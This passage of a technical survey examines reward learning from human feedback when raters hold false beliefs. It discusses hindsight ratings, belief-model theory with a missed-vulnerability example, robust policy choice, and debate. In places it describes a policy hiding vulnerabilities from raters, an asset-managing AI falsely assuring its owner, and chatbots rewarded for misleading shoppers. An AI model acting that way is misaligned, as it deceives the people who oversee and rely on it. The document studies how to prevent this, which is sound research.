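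Training also amplifies the remaining errors because it favors outputs whose returns are overestimated. Suppose a policy can produce 100 kinds of output, all truly worth 0, and a flawed belief model adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to each inferred return. The most overrated kind will have an inferred return of about 2.5, so training will favor it over an option whose true return of 2 is inferred correctly. With 10,000 kinds, the largest error is about 3.9. The average error on the old policy's outputs is therefore a poor guide to the error on the outputs that the new policy selects.

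### Ratings before and after the outcome

Asking the same people for feedback before and after they learn what happened can show how much mistaken beliefs affect their feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLHS* with 200 people who shopped with a chatbot's help. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the chatbot. They decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

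Half the participants used a chatbot trained by ordinary RLHF on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on hindsight feedback, which an evaluator gives after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model gave the feedback in both cases, so only the final test involved real people. True utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable product and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

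| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after | True utility | Rate of regretted purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before shoppers learned the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a naive learner would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Afterwards, the average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point on the five-point scale. The shoppers' requirements hadn't changed, so most of the drop probably came from shoppers correcting their beliefs, although some of it may have been annoyance at bad advice.

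The two groups also show that a belief model can transfer badly between policies. A developer who studied only users of the hindsight-trained chatbot would find that ratings were the same on average before and after the outcome, and might conclude that immediate ratings need no correction. Uncorrected immediate ratings of the other chatbot would overstate satisfaction by 1.09 points.

Hindsight feedback reduces the need for a model of the rater's beliefs, but it relies on simulated outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do less harm than errors in raters' predictions, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said and the chatbot can't gain by distorting the simulation. Their shopping task suits this approach, since whether a purchase was good depends on one fact about the product. They acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for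 longer processes with many stages. A software agent's work is often like this. For example, a faulty installation may cause no trouble until another program needs the package.

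## Methods that do not need an exact belief model

Raters differ from one another and change as training goes on, so any belief model a developer writes down will contain errors. Hindsight feedback avoids part of the problem by telling raters how things turned out. Lang and Forré still use a belief model, but they describe models that differ from the rater's true one and still lead the learner to the true return.

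### Beliefs about features

The theory replaces beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about features, such as whether a piece of code contains a security vulnerability. Let $\lambda(\tau)$ list how strongly each feature is present in trajectory $\tau$, and let $\varepsilon(o)$ list how strongly the rater believes it is present after observation $o$. If $r$ lists what each feature is worth to the rater, then

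$$G(\tau) = \lambda(\tau)\cdot r, \qquad G_O(o) = \varepsilon(o)\cdot r,$$

where $G_O$ is the observation return. A belief model consists of the features, the true and believed strengths, and any linear constraint on $r$ that the learner knows in advance, for example that two features have opposite values. The belief matrix is a special case. Its features are the individual steps of a trajectory, and $\varepsilon(o)$ gives the number of times the rater expects each step to have occurred.

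With four features, four scores can be enough to determine $r$, however many trajectories there are. Zolnouri and Cayci suggest similarly reducing the number of distinct observations by grouping raw text into task-specific categories, as some dialogue systems do. Using features requires the return to be a weighted sum of them. If a rater minds a vulnerability only in code that runs, "vulnerable code that runs" has to be a separate feature.

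### A missed vulnerability

Lang and Forré illustrate the theory with a rater who reviews code and fails to spot a vulnerability. They specify the features and the rater's beliefs but not the rewards, so this report uses invented rewards for its calculations: −10 for a vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity. The table gives the strength the rater believes each feature has and the resulting scores.

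| Snippet | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 (really 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −7 |

Suppose the learner is first given only snippets A to D. A and C show that a syntax error is worth −2 and validity is worth 3, and B then shows that simplicity is worth 1. A naive learner is told that D contains a vulnerability and assumes the rater noticed it. It solves $x + 3 = 3$, where $x$ is the value of a vulnerability, and infers that vulnerabilities are worth 0. This fits the ratings perfectly, so the developer gets no warning of the error.

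Snippet E, in which the rater does notice a vulnerability, exposes the mistake. The naive learner assumes that D and E looked the same to the rater, yet their scores are 3 and −7. Least squares fits −2 to both, which makes a vulnerability worth −5 and misses each score by 5 points. A learner that correctly models the rater as having overlooked the vulnerability in D gets no information about vulnerabilities from D. From E, it solves $x + 3 = -7$ and infers the correct value, −10.

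The half-corrected value of −5 can still lead an agent to make the wrong choice. Suppose the agent can write a simple snippet with validity 2 and one vulnerability, or write nothing, which is worth 0. The snippet's true value is $-10 + 1 + 6 = -3$. The naive learner estimates its value as 7 without snippet E and 2 with it, so in both cases it trains the agent to write the snippet, with a regret of 3.

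Assuming that the rater half-noticed the vulnerability in D, with a believed strength of 0.5, is closer to the truth, but least squares then gives −16 for a vulnerability rather than a value halfway between −5 and −10. It also gives −6.7 for a syntax error, −5.7 for simplicity and 9.7 for validity. The learner would therefore discourage simple code, even though its largest error on any score has fallen from 5 points to 2. From these five snippets, the learner can barely distinguish a rise in the value of validity from a fall in the value of everything else, so a modest contradiction can shift all four numbers.

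### Complete models that cover the true one

Lang and Forré identify two conditions that together guarantee the right return. One is that the belief model is complete, meaning that any allowed change to the feature rewards that alters a return also alters a predicted score. This holds, for example, if the observations are varied enough that every trajectory's true feature list is a weighted sum of feature lists the rater believes after seeing different observations.

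A belief model covers the true one if, whatever the rater's rewards are, it can reproduce the rater's return and the rater's feedback with a single set of feature rewards of its own. The two conditions are independent, as the code example shows:

| Assumption about snippet D | Snippets used | Complete? | Covers the true model? | Inferred value of a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater noticed | A–D | Yes | No | 0 |
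| Rater noticed | A–E | Yes | No | −5 |
| Rater missed it | A–D | No | Yes | Anything |
| Rater missed it | A–E | Yes | Yes | −10 |

A complete model that doesn't cover gives a definite wrong answer. A covering model that isn't complete allows the right answer among many others.

The proof that the two conditions suffice is short. The rows of the table $\Lambda$ hold the true feature strengths, and the rows of the table $E$ hold the believed ones, so $G = \Lambda r$ and $G_O = E r$. Hats mark the learner's versions, which may use entirely different features.

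1. Because the learner's model covers the true one, some allowed $\hat r$ satisfies both $\hat\Lambda \hat r = G$ and $\hat E \hat r = G_O$.
2. The learner doesn't know $\hat r$. It finds some allowed $\tilde r$ that fits the feedback, so $\hat E \tilde r = G_O$.
3. The difference $\tilde r - \hat r$ is also allowed, and $\hat E(\tilde r - \hat r) = 0$, so it never affects a predicted score.
4. Because the model is complete, the difference never affects a return either. Therefore $\hat\Lambda \tilde r = \hat\Lambda \hat r = G$.

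The learner can recover the return this way without knowing which features the rater has in mind. In another of their examples, a robot hand moves on a two-by-two grid and can press a button. The rater doesn't care how the scene is oriented. The learner's model treats every orientation as a separate state but requires equal rewards for equivalent ones. This model covers the rater's and is complete. Without the equal-reward requirement, it would still cover the rater's model but would no longer be complete, because the rater sees the scene only from below, and a reward for pressing the button in one position and an equal penalty for pressing it in the mirror image would cancel in every score.

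Lang and Forré prove that a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model. Adding features makes it easier to cover a rater whose concepts are unknown, but the feedback must then determine a reward for each new feature. Covering also helps little if the model is as hard to specify as the return. For example, a model whose only feature is "goodness" trivially covers a single known return, but writing it down requires knowing how good every trajectory is.

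The theorem assumes that raters report the observation return itself. Comparisons determine that return only up to a constant, which can distort the inferred rewards unless the feature strengths add up to the same total everywhere. For instance, if every compared snippet had a validity of 1, the learner could not infer the value of validity and could misjudge a snippet with a validity of 2.

### Translating between feature sets

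A developer can't check covering directly, because the rater's true model is unknown. Lang and Forré prove that it is enough for a linear translation to exist between the two sets of features. This is a matrix $\Psi$ that turns the learner's features into the rater's, for true and believed strengths alike:

$$\Psi\hat\lambda(\tau) = \lambda(\tau), \qquad \Psi\hat\varepsilon(o) = \varepsilon(o).$$

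The learner can then use the feature rewards $\hat r = \Psi^T r$, because $\hat\lambda(\tau)\cdot\Psi^T r = \Psi\hat\lambda(\tau)\cdot r = \lambda(\tau)\cdot r$, and the same equality holds for beliefs. Nobody has to know $\Psi$, because the learner finds suitable rewards by fitting the feedback.

Suppose the rater thinks in terms of "risk", which is twice the number of vulnerabilities plus the number of syntax errors, and assigns a reward of −3 to each unit of risk. A learner that counts vulnerabilities and syntax errors separately can represent this rater exactly, with a reward of −6 for each vulnerability and −3 for each syntax error.

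In the same example, covering still works despite some mistakes about what the rater noticed. If the learner thinks the rater noticed one vulnerability fewer and two syntax errors more than they did, the errors cancel and the believed risk is still right. If the learner gets only the vulnerabilities wrong, the translation fails. With covering, the developer does not need to know how the rater describes the world, but the learner still has to know what the rater noticed. This is the theory's most serious limit, because the missed vulnerability in snippet D does as much damage as before.

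The condition is also exact, and Lang and Forré leave an approximate version to future work. For least squares, the shorter argument given earlier for belief matrices also gives a bound. Suppose $\hat r$ reproduces the return exactly, but the scores it predicts differ from the raters' scores by a vector of Euclidean length $\eta$. If the assumed beliefs $\hat E$ determine all the feature rewards, the error in those rewards is at most $\eta/\hat s$, where $\hat s$ is the smallest singular value of $\hat E$. Using many overlapping features makes $\hat s$ small, so the bound is weakest for the rich models that are most likely to cover.

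### Building the model from a foundation model

Lang and Forré propose taking the features from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model. Several lines of research suggest that such models represent many human concepts linearly. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are tools that translate a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and they do so by a linear map much like $\Psi$. The proposal has four steps:

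1. Give a capable model the complete record of a trajectory and use its internal activity as $\hat\lambda(\tau)$.
2. Give what the rater saw to a version of the model that shares the rater's blind spots, and use that activity as $\hat\varepsilon(o)$.
3. Fit a linear reward to $\hat\varepsilon(o)$ so that it predicts the raters' feedback.
4. Apply the same linear reward to $\hat\lambda(\tau)$ and train the policy on the result.

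The second step is the most speculative. If the rater merely lacks information that the log doesn't contain, Lang and Forré suggest using the same model for both steps. This is ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model receives only what the rater read while it learns from feedback. It then can't attribute the rater's approval to details the rater never saw.

But a model that lacks the same information as the rater may still produce a different estimate. A rater who sees a silent log might think success and skipping equally likely, while a model that has learned how installers usually behave assigns success a probability of 75%. If the model's internal activity reflects that estimate, the learner again overestimates the rater's trust and favours the verbose flag.

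Where raters also misunderstand what they see, the model has to represent it with the same mistakes. One possible method is to put a belief prompt before the observation, such as "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator". Fine-tuning might have the same effect. Lang and Forré point out that even if the model's outputs imitate people, its internal activity may not change to match. They cite work by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, among others, in which researchers could sometimes tell from a model's internal activity that a statement was true even when the model's output contradicted it. If a prompted model still represents the vulnerability internally, $\hat\varepsilon$ will wrongly include it. Lang and Forré also cite more encouraging evidence from Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments, whose internal activity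 could predict human brain activity in the same task.

The other idea is to take $\hat\varepsilon$ from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, which might miss the same things a person would. But an early checkpoint could just as easily have different weaknesses, such as missing an obvious syntax error while recognising a well-known vulnerability. The linear reward also has to mean the same thing in the earlier and later checkpoints. If the direction that represents "vulnerability" changes between them, a reward fitted to the first will score something else in the second.

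Completeness also requires that raters sometimes notice every flaw that matters. If no rater ever spots a certain kind of vulnerability, even a perfect simulation of their beliefs reveals nothing about how much they would mind it. The raters' observations would also have to be extremely varied, because the representations of large language models have thousands of dimensions.

Lang and Forré did not test the proposal, and no one seems to have tested it since. They suggest starting with simulated raters whose features and beliefs are known, so that researchers can calculate the ambiguity and predict the result. Researchers could test the second step alone with less work by training a sparse autoencoder on the capable model, applying it to the prompted or earlier version, and checking whether the features that raters overlook disappear.

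They also suggest fitting the reward only to data where the model of the rater's beliefs is accurate. In the code example, even a naive learner immediately infers −10 from the four snippets left after dropping D. Finding the snippets to drop is easier than modelling what raters believe about them, but someone still has to know that the rater missed something in D.

### Choosing a policy that is acceptable under several belief models

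A developer who can't settle on one belief model could keep every plausible one and choose a policy that performs acceptably under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop this approach for ambiguity in the reward. They collect all the rewards that fit the feedback and choose the decision with the smallest worst-case loss. They don't discuss raters' beliefs, but a developer can apply the same rule to all the rewards that the different belief models allow.

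In the installation example, suppose other feedback has fixed the value of skipping at 0, and the developer knows only that the rater's trust in a silent log is between 0.4 and 0.75. The rater values the silent log at 3 and the verbose option at 5.

| Assumed trust | Inferred return of silent success | Regret of installing silently | Regret of installing verbosely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
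| 0.5 (correct) | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Installing silently can lose at most 1 and installing verbosely at most 2.5, so silent installation is the more cautious of the two, and it is also the right choice. A policy that chose at random, installing silently with probability 5/7, would lower the largest possible regret to 0.71, but it would lose 0.29 on average if the trust is really 0.5.

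The method also shows how large an error the remaining uncertainty could cause. Lazzati and Metelli simulated a person with preferences about objects on a road and estimated how much more that person would value one driving policy than another. With six pieces of feedback, the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.2, could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas picking an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could give an error of 1.64. The true difference was 0.39. This was a single small demonstration. Lazzati and Metelli generated the feedback to be consistent with the true reward, and they did not train a policy.

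The guarantee holds only if the set contains the true belief model, so the developer has reason to make the set large, but a large set may leave nothing useful to choose. If the set includes a model of raters who read every sign of success as a sign of failure, it allows both a reward and its opposite, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that the smallest worst-case loss may still be too large. The developer at least knows this before deploying the system, and then has to accept a weaker guarantee or collect more feedback, which can shrink the set by ruling out belief models that don't fit.

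Minimising the worst regret is not always cautious, either. With only snippets A to D, a learner that accounts for the rater missing the vulnerability can't infer what vulnerabilities are worth. If it allows any value from −20 to 20, the vulnerable snippet from before is worth between −13 and 27. The worst regret is then 27 for rejecting the snippet and 13 for writing it, so of these two options, writing it has the smaller worst regret. If the developer already knows that vulnerabilities are not desirable and rules out positive values for them, the snippet is worth between −13 and 7. The worst regret for rejecting it falls to 7, and the learner correctly rejects it.

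*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes a related worst-case method for countering reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model. The developer fits a reward model, trains a policy to score highly under it, collects human feedback on the results and refits the model. The new feedback measures the reward model's error when raters can recognise the exploit. If the policy has learned to hide vulnerabilities from raters, they report no error and the next reward model has the same error.

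### Paying for some fully informed ratings

Another option is to give raters all the information they need in a small share of cases. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing these costly ratings with cheap ones based on partial observations, and point to work by Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose on dividing a fixed budget between labels of different quality. The learner doesn't need a belief model for the fully informed ratings. If someone shows the rater the vulnerability in snippet D, the score falls from 3 to −7, and the difference is the value of the vulnerability.

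Whether full reviews are worth the extra time depends on how far false beliefs shift ordinary ratings. As a rough example, suppose an ordinary rating takes one minute, a full review takes ten, and single ratings of either kind vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5. In 1,000 minutes, a developer can collect 1,000 ordinary ratings, with a standard error of 0.16, or 100 full reviews, with a standard error of 0.5. The full reviews give the better estimate if false beliefs shift the ordinary ratings by more than about 0.47. Collecting more ordinary ratings would reduce their standard error but not this shift.

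The developer could also review a random sample and use the average gap between the two kinds of rating to correct the rest. The gap depends on the policy that produced the sample, so the developer would have to review new samples for each new policy. The correction must also differ by kind of output. If raters overrate vulnerable code by 10 points and judge everything else correctly, subtracting the average gap from every score does not fix the ranking.

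The main difficulty is that giving the rater full information may be impossible. To show the rater the vulnerability in D, someone must first find it, and the rater must then understand the evidence.

### Letting raters question the system

The system often has information about its own work that the rater lacks, so raters could ask it questions. Lang and colleagues say this would bring the situation closer to RLHF with full observation. If the answers are accurate, the rater would have fewer false beliefs, and the learner would no longer need to model them. They compare the problem of getting accurate answers to eliciting latent knowledge, a research programme Paul Christiano and colleagues set out in 2021 to get a model to report what it has internally registered about the world. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved.

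The method needs a way to read the system's beliefs instead of a model of the rater's. Someone has to translate the system's beliefs into terms a person understands, and the system's answers have to be honest. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages a person's assets and assures them that the value is rising when it isn't. Training on feedback can encourage such answers, because raters who check an answer only against the evidence they already have will reward a comforting false answer as much as a true one.

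One method is to read the system's internal activity instead of relying on its answers. Researchers have had some success detecting false statements this way, but when nobody knows the truth, they can't check the detector's results any more than they can check the system's answers.

Another approach is to have AI systems check one another. Lang and Forré cite a study by William Saunders and colleagues in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. They also cite experiments on debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge. Optimising the debaters for persuasiveness made judges better at identifying the truth. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a single model became more persuasive and raters became less accurate. The difference may be that each debater has an opponent that benefits from exposing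 its false claims. Debate improves raters' beliefs, but a belief-aware learner would still need a model of what raters believe after hearing both sides.

### Mistaken beliefs about what happens next

Raters who see everything in a clip may still be wrong about what would have followed it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a preference model that separates such beliefs from the rater's goals. The rater scores a clip by the rewards in it plus $V(s_T)$, which is how much reward they expect after its last state:

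$$S(\tau) = V(s_T) + \sum_{t<T} r(s_t,a_t), \qquad P(\tau \succ \tau') = \sigma\big(S(\tau) - S(\tau')\big).$$

The learner fits $r$ and $V$ together and then trains the policy on $r$ alone. It never assumes that $V$ is accurate.

In one example, a rater wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step has a reward of −1. A one-step clip takes the robot to the left edge of a grid, while a two-step clip has a total reward of −2. A rater who thinks the left edge is a dead end may prefer the longer clip. A second rater, who wrongly thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, prefers the shorter clip. A learner that assumes the second rater knows the real layout may infer a reward for moving left. The new model can instead explain the preference by a high $V$ at the left edge.

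$r$ can be separated from $V$ because $r$ enters at every step of a clip, while $V$ enters only at the end. When two clips end in the same state, the two values of $V$ cancel and the comparison depends only on the rewards. Marklund and Van Roy prove a more general result, assuming that raters prefer the clip they imagine leads to the better future, and that where a clip ends has no lasting effect on the imagined future. Under these assumptions, if $r$ and $V$ together reproduce all the rater's preferences, then $r$ ranks futures as the rater does, however wrong the rater is about the environment. Adding fictitious states extends the theorem to some raters who break these assumptions, such as those who ignore the future.

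The model was tested on a five-by-five grid with two simulated raters who both wanted the robot in the top right corner. One knew that walls block the robot, and the other thought the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward from both, even when no two clips in a comparison ended in the same state. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 states. Making the raters' expectations about the future up to eight times as large slowed learning considerably, but comparing clips with the same ending removed most of the slowdown.

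This evidence comes from raters who followed the assumed rule exactly. Marklund and Van Roy show that the model also works for raters who count only the rewards in the clip, because $V$ can be zero. The model and the two older preference models they compare it with all fail for raters who judge the quality of each decision using false beliefs about the environment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that some people judge the quality of decisions, so a developer can't assume that the model fits every rater.

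The model also assumes that a rater's expectations depend only on where the clip ends. But a clip of a car drifting across its lane may convince the rater that the car drives badly, and lower their expectations more than the final position alone would. The learner would then count some of the rater's worry about future crashes as part of the reward for drifting. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to raters who learn about the environment from the clips, but they don't develop this.

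They also say that they don't address partial observability. A silent log hides the final state along with the events, so in the installation example, a rater with trust $p$ would value it at

$$p\,\big[6 + V(\text{installed})\big] + (1-p)\,\big[0 + V(\text{not installed})\big].$$

The values of $V$ no longer cancel reliably, because the rater can have different beliefs about where two runs ended even when both ended in the same state. A learner that combined the two models would still need $p$, and an error in $p$ would affect both the inferred value of the future and the inferred reward for the installation.
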